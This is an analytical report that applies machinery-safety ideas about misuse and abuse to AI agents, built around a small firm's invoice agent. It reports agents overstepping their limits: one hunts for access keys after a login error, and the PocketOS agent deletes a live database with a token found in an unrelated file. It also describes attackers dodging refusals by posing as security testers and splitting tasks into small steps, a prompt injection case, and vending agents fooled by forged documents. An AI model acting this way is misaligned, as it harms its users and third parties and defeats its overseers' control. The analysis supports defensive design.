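Machinery safety has two decades of figures on how ordinary users treat safeguards. In 2004 German accident insurers surveyed safety inspectors, company safety specialists and others from industry, most of them on training courses. The 940 respondents estimated, on average, that users had bypassed just under 37% of protective devices (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*). *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and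 Windemuth, 2006) breaks this down into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are averages of opinions, and the company safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

The insurers also studied 202 actual cases. Inspectors filled in a detailed form whenever they found a bypassed device on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out, so the sample probably contains too many bypasses that are easy to see. According to Apfeld and colleagues, bypassing a device took about 12 minutes on average, and roughly three quarters of the bypasses required no special tool or key. Most of the machines were fairly modern. Where operators had bypassed a guard for automatic running or setting up, about 30 to 40% of the machines had no safe way to do that work with the guard in place. Operators who had bypassed a guard for one task usually left it bypassed afterwards.

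Operators also rated the danger from the bypass much lower than inspectors did, at 2.53 compared with 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), and over 80% of operators did not feel unsafe. The researchers attribute this to experience, because someone who has reached past a guard a thousand times without injury concludes that nothing ever happens. Employers tolerated the bypass in nearly 60% of cases. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to do it, and in 10 the means of bypassing, such as a key or a code, came with the machine.

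The insurers' institute repeated the survey with 839 respondents between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that users defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines. This figure covers machines in all sectors, so it does not show a decline from the earlier 37%, which covered protective devices in metalworking. For wood and metal companies alone, the new estimate was 39.6%. The tasks respondents most often named as occasions for defeating safeguards were fault-finding (63%), setting up (52%) and repair (51%). In companies whose managers tolerated the practice, the estimate was 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere.

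### Rating the incentive in advance

The standard ISO 14119 contains a method for predicting this behaviour before a machine goes on sale. It covers interlocking devices, such as the switch that stops a machine when someone opens the guard. The current edition dates from 2024, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery interlocking devices associated with guards*. Two manufacturers of safety equipment describe the method in Pilz's *Stop manipulation* and Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*. The designer:

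1. meets the basic requirements for choosing and installing the device;
2. rates what the operator would gain by working without it, as nothing, a minor benefit or a substantial one, in each operating mode (automatic running, setting up, test run, process monitoring and service);
3. removes or reduces that gain by changing the design, or by adding an operating mode in which people can do the work safely;
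4. makes the device harder to defeat if an incentive remains.

Tamper-proof screws and coded keys come last because people bypass a guard in proportion to what they gain by it, according to the earlier studies summarized in Pilz's *How can a machine control system designer consider* (2009). An amendment by ISO (2007) to an older edition of a standard also bases the extent of the measures on how likely an attempt is and how dangerous it would be. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes a matrix and an app that the German insurers developed for the rating.

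The method transfers easily to approval prompts, the requests that a user confirm an action before the agent takes it. For the invoice agent, the rating might look like this:

| Work | What the owner gains without prompts | Design that removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the inbox | Substantial: hundreds of prompts, nearly all harmless | Read-only access without prompts |
| Entering invoices in the books | Substantial | The agent writes drafts, and the owner confirms them once a day |
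| Repairing a failed bank connection | Substantial: the owner wants it working now | A repair mode in which the agent can test the connection but not pay |
| Paying a known supplier the agreed price | Minor | One list of payments to confirm |
| Paying into a supplier's new bank account | Almost nothing, because this is rare | Always ask, and show the old and new account numbers |

If a provider shows the same prompt before all five, the owner has a strong reason to turn every prompt off, including the one for the new bank account.

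### Granting wider access than the task needs

Narrow permissions take time to set up, and an agent with too few permissions keeps stopping. Users therefore tend to grant more access than the task requires, particularly when a connection fails and they just want it to work.

The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users can write rules that let certain commands run without approval. A rule that allows one code-formatting command is narrow, but a rule that allows any program written in Python is almost unlimited, because such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such rules by hand by June 2026. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every command outright and another 43% whose rules allow nearly as much. Many of these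 users probably believe they have allowed much less.

Giving an agent more access than it needs is dangerous because it may use whatever it finds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error during a task and, instead of asking the user, began searching the computer's settings for other access keys. The user had left those keys where the agent could get them, but had not told it to use them.

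The provider can guard against this by starting the agent with read-only access and having it request more for a particular task. The extra permission would expire when the task is done. The invoice agent could prepare payments but not release them. A warning to "grant only the access you need" is a poor substitute, since most owners don't know what access they need.

### Confirming approval prompts unread

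In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%. A high rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern routine commands that users should approve. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention when asked about the whole job, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

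An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once per session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

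Anthropic put the same commands to an automatic checker, a separate AI model that reviews each action before it runs. The checker blocked 89%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had let through, and 110 got past both. Anthropic sells the checker as part of its product, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own code. Still, real users would have to block several times as many commands as the testers did before prompts could count as a dependable safeguard.

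Showing fewer prompts should help, but even early in a session five out of six dangerous commands got through. In machinery terms, an approval prompt is closer to a warning than a safeguard, because it protects only a user who reads and understands it. A provider that relies mainly on the prompt has gone straight to the last of the three steps. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed to help the people overseeing them stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

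### Leaving an agent unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions to examine how much freedom users allow. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

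Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift in how people supervise, from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the study doesn't measure whether users intervened soon enough to prevent damage. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up earlier.

Long unattended runs were rare at the time. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from 25 minutes a few months before. A separate sample of agents built by Anthropic's customers is more concerning. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes are hardest to spot. The count may have missed human checks elsewhere in the customers' systems.

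Leaving an agent alone is misuse only if the provider has made supervision a condition of use, and providers increasingly advertise unsupervised use. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer who started an agent at 10 p.m. and let it work until 5 a.m. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the automatic checker, presents frequent prompts as a drawback because they keep users from starting a large task and walking away.

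An agent therefore has to be safe when nobody answers. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running where it cannot ask anyone, the process ends. For the invoice agent, ending the process could leave a supplier unpaid over a long weekend. A better design would hold the doubtful payment, make the others, and send the owner a message.

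### Running on live data instead of a copy

Software developers are supposed to try a risky change on a copy of a database before touching the one that customers depend on. The copy takes time to make and is soon out of date, so people skip this step. The building firm has only one set of books and probably doesn't know how to copy them safely, so the agent will make its first attempt on the real accounts.

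In its log of internal incidents, Anthropic describes an agent that tried to restructure a live database, and warns of agents that mistake a shared system for a test system. The later section on harm in intended use covers cases where agents deleted live databases.

There is some evidence on how serious the harm gets, but less on how often users take this risk. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The scale ran from 0 to 10, with 7 for harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic checker. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

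Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible advice for an expert who reads every command, but for other users it relies on the kind of review that failed in Anthropic's own experiment.

A copy that the provider supplies corresponds to the extra operating mode in ISO 14119. The accounting agent could do its first month's work in a copy of the books and show the owner the differences, with one button to accept them. The owner would then have little reason to work unsafely, because the safe way would take no extra effort.

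### Giving an agent a task beyond its competence

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and offered to deliver goods in person. Some months later, a system with more capable models and a second agent acting as chief executive did much better at Anthropic's offices. But the same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

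Models have improved much since then, so the particular mistakes are out of date, but the comparison still shows that success in one office did not predict success in the other. An owner who has watched the agent handle two hundred invoices correctly will naturally trust it with a tax return, just as the machine operators came to trust a press without its guard.

Asking an agent to prepare a tax return is foreseeable misuse if its instructions exclude that task. If the agent is described as being for "all your office work", the same request is intended use, even if the agent fails completely.

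A provider that sells an agent for open-ended tasks cannot treat an open-ended instruction as misuse, even if the user could have been clearer. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches of a software project, and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local ones.

Few users can judge an agent's competence in advance, so the agent needs to recognise when a task is beyond its ability and stop. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but concedes that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. If the provider already knows that the agent does a task badly, it is safer for the agent to refuse the task than to rely on it to notice its limits.

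### Is it misuse if the provider supplies the switch?

Claude Code has a setting that turns off all approval prompts. Its name begins with "dangerously", and Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. Yet a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals bypassed, according to Anthropic's August figures, and 62% of users have used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

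Using this setting could be called misuse because the provider has warned against it and the user has to choose it. But a warning in the setting's name is a weak condition of use. If the instructions list the setting as one of several ways to run the agent, it is part of the intended use. If they reserve it for a computer with nothing valuable on it, someone who uses it on the company's main system is misusing the agent. Since a quarter of sessions start with this setting, no provider could claim that the misuse was unforeseeable.

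It would be hard to call it abuse when a user turns off a safeguard through a setting in the product's own menu. Reed, the lifting-equipment engineer, counts deliberately overriding a load sensor as abuse, but in that example the manufacturer had fitted the sensor to prevent overloading and supplied no override. The closer parallel is the ten German cases in which the means of bypassing a guard came with the machine. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards, and DGUV warns that operators may take this as encouragement. A menu setting encourages users at least as much as seeing staff do it.

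Removing the setting might not help. Some experts need an agent that never stops, and others would write rules allowing every command, which has nearly the same effect and is harder to notice. ISO 14119 suggests keeping the setting but making it safe, for example by letting it work only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent cannot reach anything important. Anthropic says its sandbox is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, so the provider would have to make the sandbox easier to use before requiring it.

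The automatic checker is a different case because it is on by default. It has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since 14 August 2026, and Anthropic has since extended it to most of its Claude apps. Someone who never sees an approval prompt because of this default is using the agent as intended, so any harm that follows comes from intended use. In Anthropic's March tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

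The checker also weakens the defence of the older setting. The three-step method allows a warning only as a last resort. Now that a safeguard can catch most dangerous commands and rarely get in the way, a provider can no longer say that the only choice is between endless prompts and none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) argues that how much an agent does alone can be a deliberate design decision by its developer. A user who changes the setting is choosing among options that the provider designed, and the provider has to assess the result under either label.

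### Does hindsight make every misuse foreseeable?

After an accident, almost any misuse looks obvious. Reed's imaginary inspector asks whether the manufacturer didn't expect the misuse sooner or later, but always asks after someone has already done it. Providers can reasonably object that if authorities judge every case this way, any misuse that happens will count as foreseeable.

The answer is to make the judgement before launch, in writing and with a date, from evidence that is available at that point. Four tests seem practical:

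1. **Incentive.** Does the misuse save the user noticeable time or trouble on a particular task? The ISO 14119 rating answers this without any accident data.
2. **Ease.** Can the user do it within a minute or so, with what is at hand? The European standard that Apfeld and colleagues cite treats a guard as easy to defeat if a person can do it by hand or with a readily available object such as a screw, a key or a coin. For an agent, the equivalent is a tick box, a menu or a typed sentence.
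3. **Record.** Have users of this agent, or of similar ones, already done it? Usage logs, support requests and published incidents all count.
4. **Trial.** Do ordinary users do it when they work on realistic tasks without knowing what the observer is measuring? The provider should choose the threshold beforehand and set it lower when the possible harm is greater.

A strong incentive combined with an easy method should be enough to call a misuse predictable, because a new product has no record. A clear record or trial result should also be enough, even if nobody can explain why users behave that way. Approving an agent's actions without reading them meets all four tests of incentive, method, record and trial result. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, 86% approved a dangerous command, and there had been similar evidence in the logs months earlier.

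Some misuse fails every test of foreseeability. Suppose the foreman starts entering his working hours in the field for invoice amounts, and the agent pays them out as euros. This gains him nothing over writing the hours in a notebook, no other customer has reported it, and nobody in a trial would have done it. The provider could fairly call this misuse unforeseeable until the first report arrives.

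Whether a misuse counts as predictable also depends on how broadly the provider describes it. "Users will be careless" is too broad to help designers because it covers every accident. "The owner approves a forged invoice from a roofing supplier on a Friday" is so specific that nobody could have predicted it. A useful description gives the action, the task and the reason, as in "the user approves payments without reading them because forty arrive in a row".

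Providers would apply these tests to their own products, so a company could avoid collecting usage data and then claim it knew of no misuse. The tests of incentive and ease guard against this because an outsider can apply both by using the agent for an afternoon.

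## Abuse by users who mean harm and by outsiders who take over an agent

Under machinery guidance, makers are expected to design for careless users, but responsibility for deliberate abuse falls mostly on the abuser. Whether AI providers may also leave that responsibility to the abuser depends partly on who the abuser is. The owner of the building firm could tell the invoice agent to bill two hundred households for repairs that nobody carried out, which would make the owner a malicious user. Or a fraudster could email the firm an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay into a different bank account. If the agent obeyed, the owner would be the victim and would have misused nothing. Gardhouse and colleagues also distinguish malicious users from outsiders who hijack someone else's agent.

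### The case for leaving abuse to the abuser

The exclusion of abuse is reasonable for machines if four premises are true:

1. Abuse is rare. Hardly anyone buys a work platform in order to hurt people with it.
2. Abuse takes effort. Converting a crane for a job it was never meant to do requires tools, skill and time.
3. Abuse harms mainly the abuser, who is standing in the basket when the platform tips over.
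4. The maker cannot prevent abuse, because after the sale the machine is on somebody else's site.

Even with machines, abuse can hurt people who did not choose the risk, since a platform can fall on someone below. If abuse mostly hurt those who chose the risk, designing against it would make every platform more expensive and awkward for honest customers and protect few other people.

Whoever deliberately misuses an agent is morally responsible for doing so, but the agent's maker may still have a duty to guard against misuse. Customers expect a bank to have a safe, even though a robber is to blame for a robbery.

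### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

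Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got round this by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Companies pay specialists to attack their systems to find weaknesses, and this work involves many of the same steps, so a single request may not reveal any abuse. The campaign was abuse because of its purpose and because the targets had not agreed to it, and the attackers lied about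 both.

The agent also overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though models have improved since. The whole account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used and which can see only how people use its own models.

### How rare abuse is, and how much effort it takes

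*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to study, so it leaves out some banned accounts as well as all abusers who weren't caught. Even so, abusers are probably a very small share of all users.

The risk can still be large, because one abuser can reach many victims, and the machinery method counts severe harms even when they are unlikely. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher also rose, from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how worrying the AI's contribution was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

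The group behind the 2025 campaign had ample resources and built its own software to coordinate many copies of the agent. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on activity between December 2025 and August 2026, finds that this method has since spread to criminals and lone individuals. Anyone can now download attack software that does much of the coordination. In one case, a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys kept up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic believes this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

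Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what most abusers do. In the larger sample of banned accounts, 69% had used the AI to develop tools such as malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Presumably most of the others did this without the AI or never reached that stage.

Still, an abuser's skill has become a poor guide to the danger. Guru and colleagues report that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The median account had used the AI for 16 distinct attack techniques, a range that five years ago might have suggested a well-funded and experienced group.

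### Who gets hurt

These attacks mainly harm people other than the abuser. One group of suspected extortionists described in Anthropic's threat report took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another member of the same network broke into a software company and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a separate case, a suspected Russian espionage group copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

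The people in those records had not bought an agent or accepted any risk. The attackers risked a ban and perhaps prosecution, but unlike a worker who overloads a platform, they were in no physical danger. Machinery law protects bystanders during intended use and foreseeable misuse. An assessment that excludes abuse omits that protection in the cases where bystanders suffer most.

It can also be hard to identify the abuser. The extortionists stole keys to AI services from several of their victims and used one key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. An investigator who looked only at the account name would have blamed the company whose key was stolen.

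### What a provider can see and stop

A provider that runs an AI model on its own servers processes every request, whereas a crane maker rarely sees a crane after delivery. The provider can refuse a request, close an account or improve a safeguard for all customers at once. After detecting the espionage campaign, Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate, and expanded its detection systems. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models had safeguards that blocked some prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, as soon as a user asked for it.

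A model provider can also see patterns that no single customer can. Suppose a criminal opens fifty accounts and gives each one a small, innocent-looking part of an attack. A deployer sees only its own agent, and an agent provider sees only its own customers. The model provider may see all fifty accounts, even if they use agents from different companies. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that model providers have far more leverage over misuse than deployers do, because they decide when to release a capability and who may use it.

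Some evidence suggests that prevention works. Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it, although attackers were using its other models throughout the period. However, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out only in June 2026, and the report would not include abuse that escaped detection.

Preventing abuse also burdens honest users. A filter that blocks attacks will also block some of the security specialists who test their clients' systems, so Anthropic runs a verification programme that lets defenders continue work that could also help attackers. Monitoring is intrusive too, since the building firm's agent handles wages, bank details and private letters. A provider can limit the intrusion by having software search for signs of abuse and letting staff read only what it flags, but customers still have to trust the provider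 with the data that isn't flagged.

A provider that publishes its model for anyone to download is closer to the crane maker, because it cannot monitor the copies or switch them off. But it can test the model beforehand and decide not to publish it. The premise that a maker cannot prevent abuse therefore applies only after the provider has chosen to publish.

Some criminals blocked by one provider will move to a model with weaker safeguards, but they will often get a less capable model or have to spend more time on the attack. Moving also becomes harder as more providers adopt the same safeguards.

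Anthropic defends releasing such capable models by arguing that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. But ekr (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, judges that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. If that is right, the benefit to defenders supports giving them access first but does little to justify leaving abuse out of the risk assessment.

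### Malicious users in the EU Code of Practice

EU rules for the most capable models already depart from the machinery exclusion. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm from a model's advanced capabilities. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

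The Code names four risks that a provider must always assess. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The other three largely concern malicious users:

- **Weapons:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or makes an attack much more damaging.
- **Cyberattacks:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
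- **Manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The provider works out scenarios in which each harm could occur, and then tests the model. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the abusers in the scenario. They must also give the model the tools it would have in practice, so if companies will build the model into agents, the testers must test it as an agent. The provider also tests whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. In most cases, qualified outside evaluators must test the model as well.

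The provider then estimates the probability and severity of the harm and decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced the risk. The provider continues monitoring after release, and one suggested method is to collect information about customers who break the rules of use.

The Code lists the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the sources of risk. A signatory therefore has to consider how many people might want to break the law and how capable they are, whereas ISO's draft lets a machine designer ignore illegal behaviour. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first. Warnings are the last of the three steps for machinery, but none of the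 Code's examples is a warning, presumably because a warning doesn't stop someone who intends harm.

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many of the safeguards work best against a single harmful request, such as a question about building a weapon. They are less effective when an agent takes a long series of harmless-looking steps, as happened in the espionage campaign.

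Smaller crimes also fall outside the Code. Two hundred false repair bills are serious for the households but are not a systemic risk. The AI Act's general definition of foreseeable misuse could cover them, since it requires only that the behaviour be predictable, not that it be in good faith. But a provider has to assess foreseeable misuse only if its agent is high-risk, and an invoice agent normally is not.

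A better rule for agents would drop the exclusion and consider, for each form of abuse, whether the provider can predict it, how badly it could hurt people other than the abuser, and whether the provider can stop it without unreasonably burdening honest users. False billing is predictable, since the agent is meant to send invoices and this kind of fraud is old, and it could seriously hurt others. Stopping it is harder because a false bill looks much like a real one, but a provider could notice when a firm that normally sends ten bills a month suddenly sends two hundred to strangers.

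### When an outsider plants the instructions

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. It is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of an email or web page as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information.

Gardhouse and colleagues cite an attack on Google's coding agent, Antigravity, that the security firm PromptArmor described in November 2025. Hidden instructions on a website led the agent to collect the user's login details and code and send them to the attacker. Programmers routinely consult websites, so a user in this position is using the agent for its intended purpose.

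Intended use, foreseeable misuse and abuse all describe what the user does. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text to take over the agent, while the user does nothing unusual. The outsider is an abuser in the everyday sense, but is not a user of the agent. Risk assessors should therefore treat prompt injection as a hazard of intended use. Machinery guidance makes a similar exception for criminals who break into a machine's controls.

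Article 15(5) of the AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This wording is broad enough to cover prompt injection. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the attacks the article lists, such as tampering with training data, are a poor match for cases where an outsider steers an agent through a long task.

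The danger depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent is more likely to come across planted instructions if it can browse the open web, and it can act on them only if it has tools for actions such as sending email or money (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used*). Criminals have already manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Stein examined about 177,000 publicly available agent tools and used downloads to estimate how much people use them. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A download does not prove that an agent ever used the tool, but the trend towards tools that make changes is clear.

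ekr writes that nobody knows how to secure an agent completely against malicious input, and that current best practice is to assume the agent will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. Under the three-step method, this means starting with the design. The part of the invoice agent that reads emails should be unable to release payments. A change to a supplier's bank account should take effect only after someone at the firm has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

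Warning customers not to let the agent read messages from strangers would be useless, because its job is to read suppliers' emails. A provider might still write such a condition into its terms so that every successful injection counts as the customer's misuse. The terms would then contradict the advertisement, and the provider would be blaming the customer for something the customer could neither see nor prevent.

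The owner may have increased the harm from the fraud by giving the agent full control of the bank account. That was foreseeable misuse, but the owner is still a victim rather than an abuser.

### Customers who talk an agent into giving goods away

Anthropic's vending-machine trials fall between predictable behaviour and abuse. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, ran the first trial with Anthropic. Willison's *Project Vend* reports that the agent, called Claudius, had instructions to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. After that trial, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business, although it saw ways to fix most of the failures.

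Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* went further than the Anthropic employees who had asked for discounts. They first persuaded the agent to hold a free promotion meant to last a few hours, according to Futurism. The newspaper's director of data journalism then told the agent that it was breaking a company rule and demanded that it stop charging, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). The rule was invented, but all prices dropped to zero. When a second agent, acting as chief executive, ended the promotion, a reporter responded with forged documents in which "the board" suspended the chief executive's authority and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*.

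None of the journalists did anything wrong. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that carries the *Journal*'s account, reports that Anthropic's stress testers designed the trial to see what happens when an agent gets autonomy, money and human colleagues. It is harder to classify ordinary customers who do the same to a shop that has not invited them to.

Asking for a discount is not misuse, because haggling is lawful and an agent that sells things to people will meet customers who want to pay less. Inventing a company rule is dishonest, and it is foreseeable misuse by the tests of incentive and ease, because a customer could get free goods by typing one sentence. Forging a board resolution to obtain goods would probably be fraud, so it is abuse under the lawfulness test.

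Deliberate abuse is predictable. In June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* tried out a purchasing agent from Andon Labs and immediately tried to break it, according to Fortune (2026). The agent refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and one editor had another AI produce a fake letter on hotel letterhead. Journalists who know they are testing a product will try harder than ordinary customers, so such tests don't show how common these tricks would be. But AI has made the tricks easier, since people without the skill to forge a letter can now produce one in a minute.

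Customers who talk an agent into giving goods away are behaving predictably, so the provider has to design for all of them, including forgers. Whether a forger is also an abuser matters for deciding who should repay the shop, but it should not affect the risk assessment. In either case, the agent's weakness is that it accepts a customer's word about who is in charge.

The provider can do a lot to limit this abuse. After Anthropic added the supervising agent in its own offices, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, The Decoder reports. Anthropic found that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as it kept changing the setup. But the supervisor was vulnerable to the same forged documents as the agent it supervised. A minimum price in the payment software, which only the shop's owner could change through a separate login, would have kept the machine charging for its goods regardless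 of what the two agents believed.

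## Harm from an agent that is being used as intended

An agent can also do damage when nobody misuses it and no outsider interferes. Suppose the owner of the building firm asks the invoice agent to sort out the supplier invoices, as the product page suggests, and finds the next morning that the agent has deleted the purchase ledger. The owner gave the agent an advertised task in an ordinary way, so by the logic of machinery safety, responsibility for the harm falls first on the maker.

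Real incidents are rarely so clear, because the provider can nearly always point afterward to something the user should have done differently, such as keeping a better backup or granting less access.

### Three ways an agent can fail

An agent shows a lack of competence when it tries to do what the user wants but does it badly. For example, the invoice agent reads €1,100 as €11,000 and pays the larger sum.

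An agent acts beyond its authority when it takes a step the user has not permitted, even if it has the means to take it. For example, a user might tell an agent to prepare payments but not release them, and the agent might find the bank's confirmation code in an old email and release them itself.

An agent can also carry out a reasonable instruction by a method nobody wanted. For example, an owner asks an agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, and it pays every one on Thursday, leaving too little in the account for wages. Each payment is correct and permitted, but the owner would have objected to the plan as a whole. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an older case from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

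These failures have different remedies. Realistic trials reveal a lack of competence, and the provider can then improve the agent or exclude the task. Software-enforced permissions stop an agent from exceeding its authority, whatever its reasons. Neither remedy does much when the agent uses a method the user doesn't want, because the agent works well and breaks no rule. To prevent this, the agent has to show its plan or ask the user before it acts. A single incident can combine several of these failures, as both of the following cases do.

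### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live production database. The cloud company Railway stored the data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* a little over 30 hours later, when the recent data still seemed lost.

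According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging live systems, and its advice to users emphasised human approval for privileged operations. Railway had promoted a connector for AI agents the day before the incident. In November 2026 it was still marketing to users of such agents, offering to connect Cursor and other coding agents with one command to let them "deploy and operate your apps". Its sample session included a question about what was running in production.

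PocketOS had given the agent a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The project's settings contained explicit safety rules. The agent later quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of the code, unless the user requested them. Nobody had deliberately given the agent access to the live database, but a file unrelated to the task contained a Railway access token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. Crane did not know that the token could also delete data, and Railway had not warned of this when PocketOS created the token.

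Crane reports the following sequence:

1. The agent found that some login details in the staging environment did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so, and found the one for web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion command, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation.
5. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, together with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

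Several safeguards were missing or failed. Railway's tokens could not be restricted to one type of operation or one environment, although customers had been asking for this for years. Its API had no confirmation step for deleting a live volume. Cursor's guardrails did not stop the command either. Crane concludes that rules written for the model are only advice, and that the systems that execute commands must enforce the limits.

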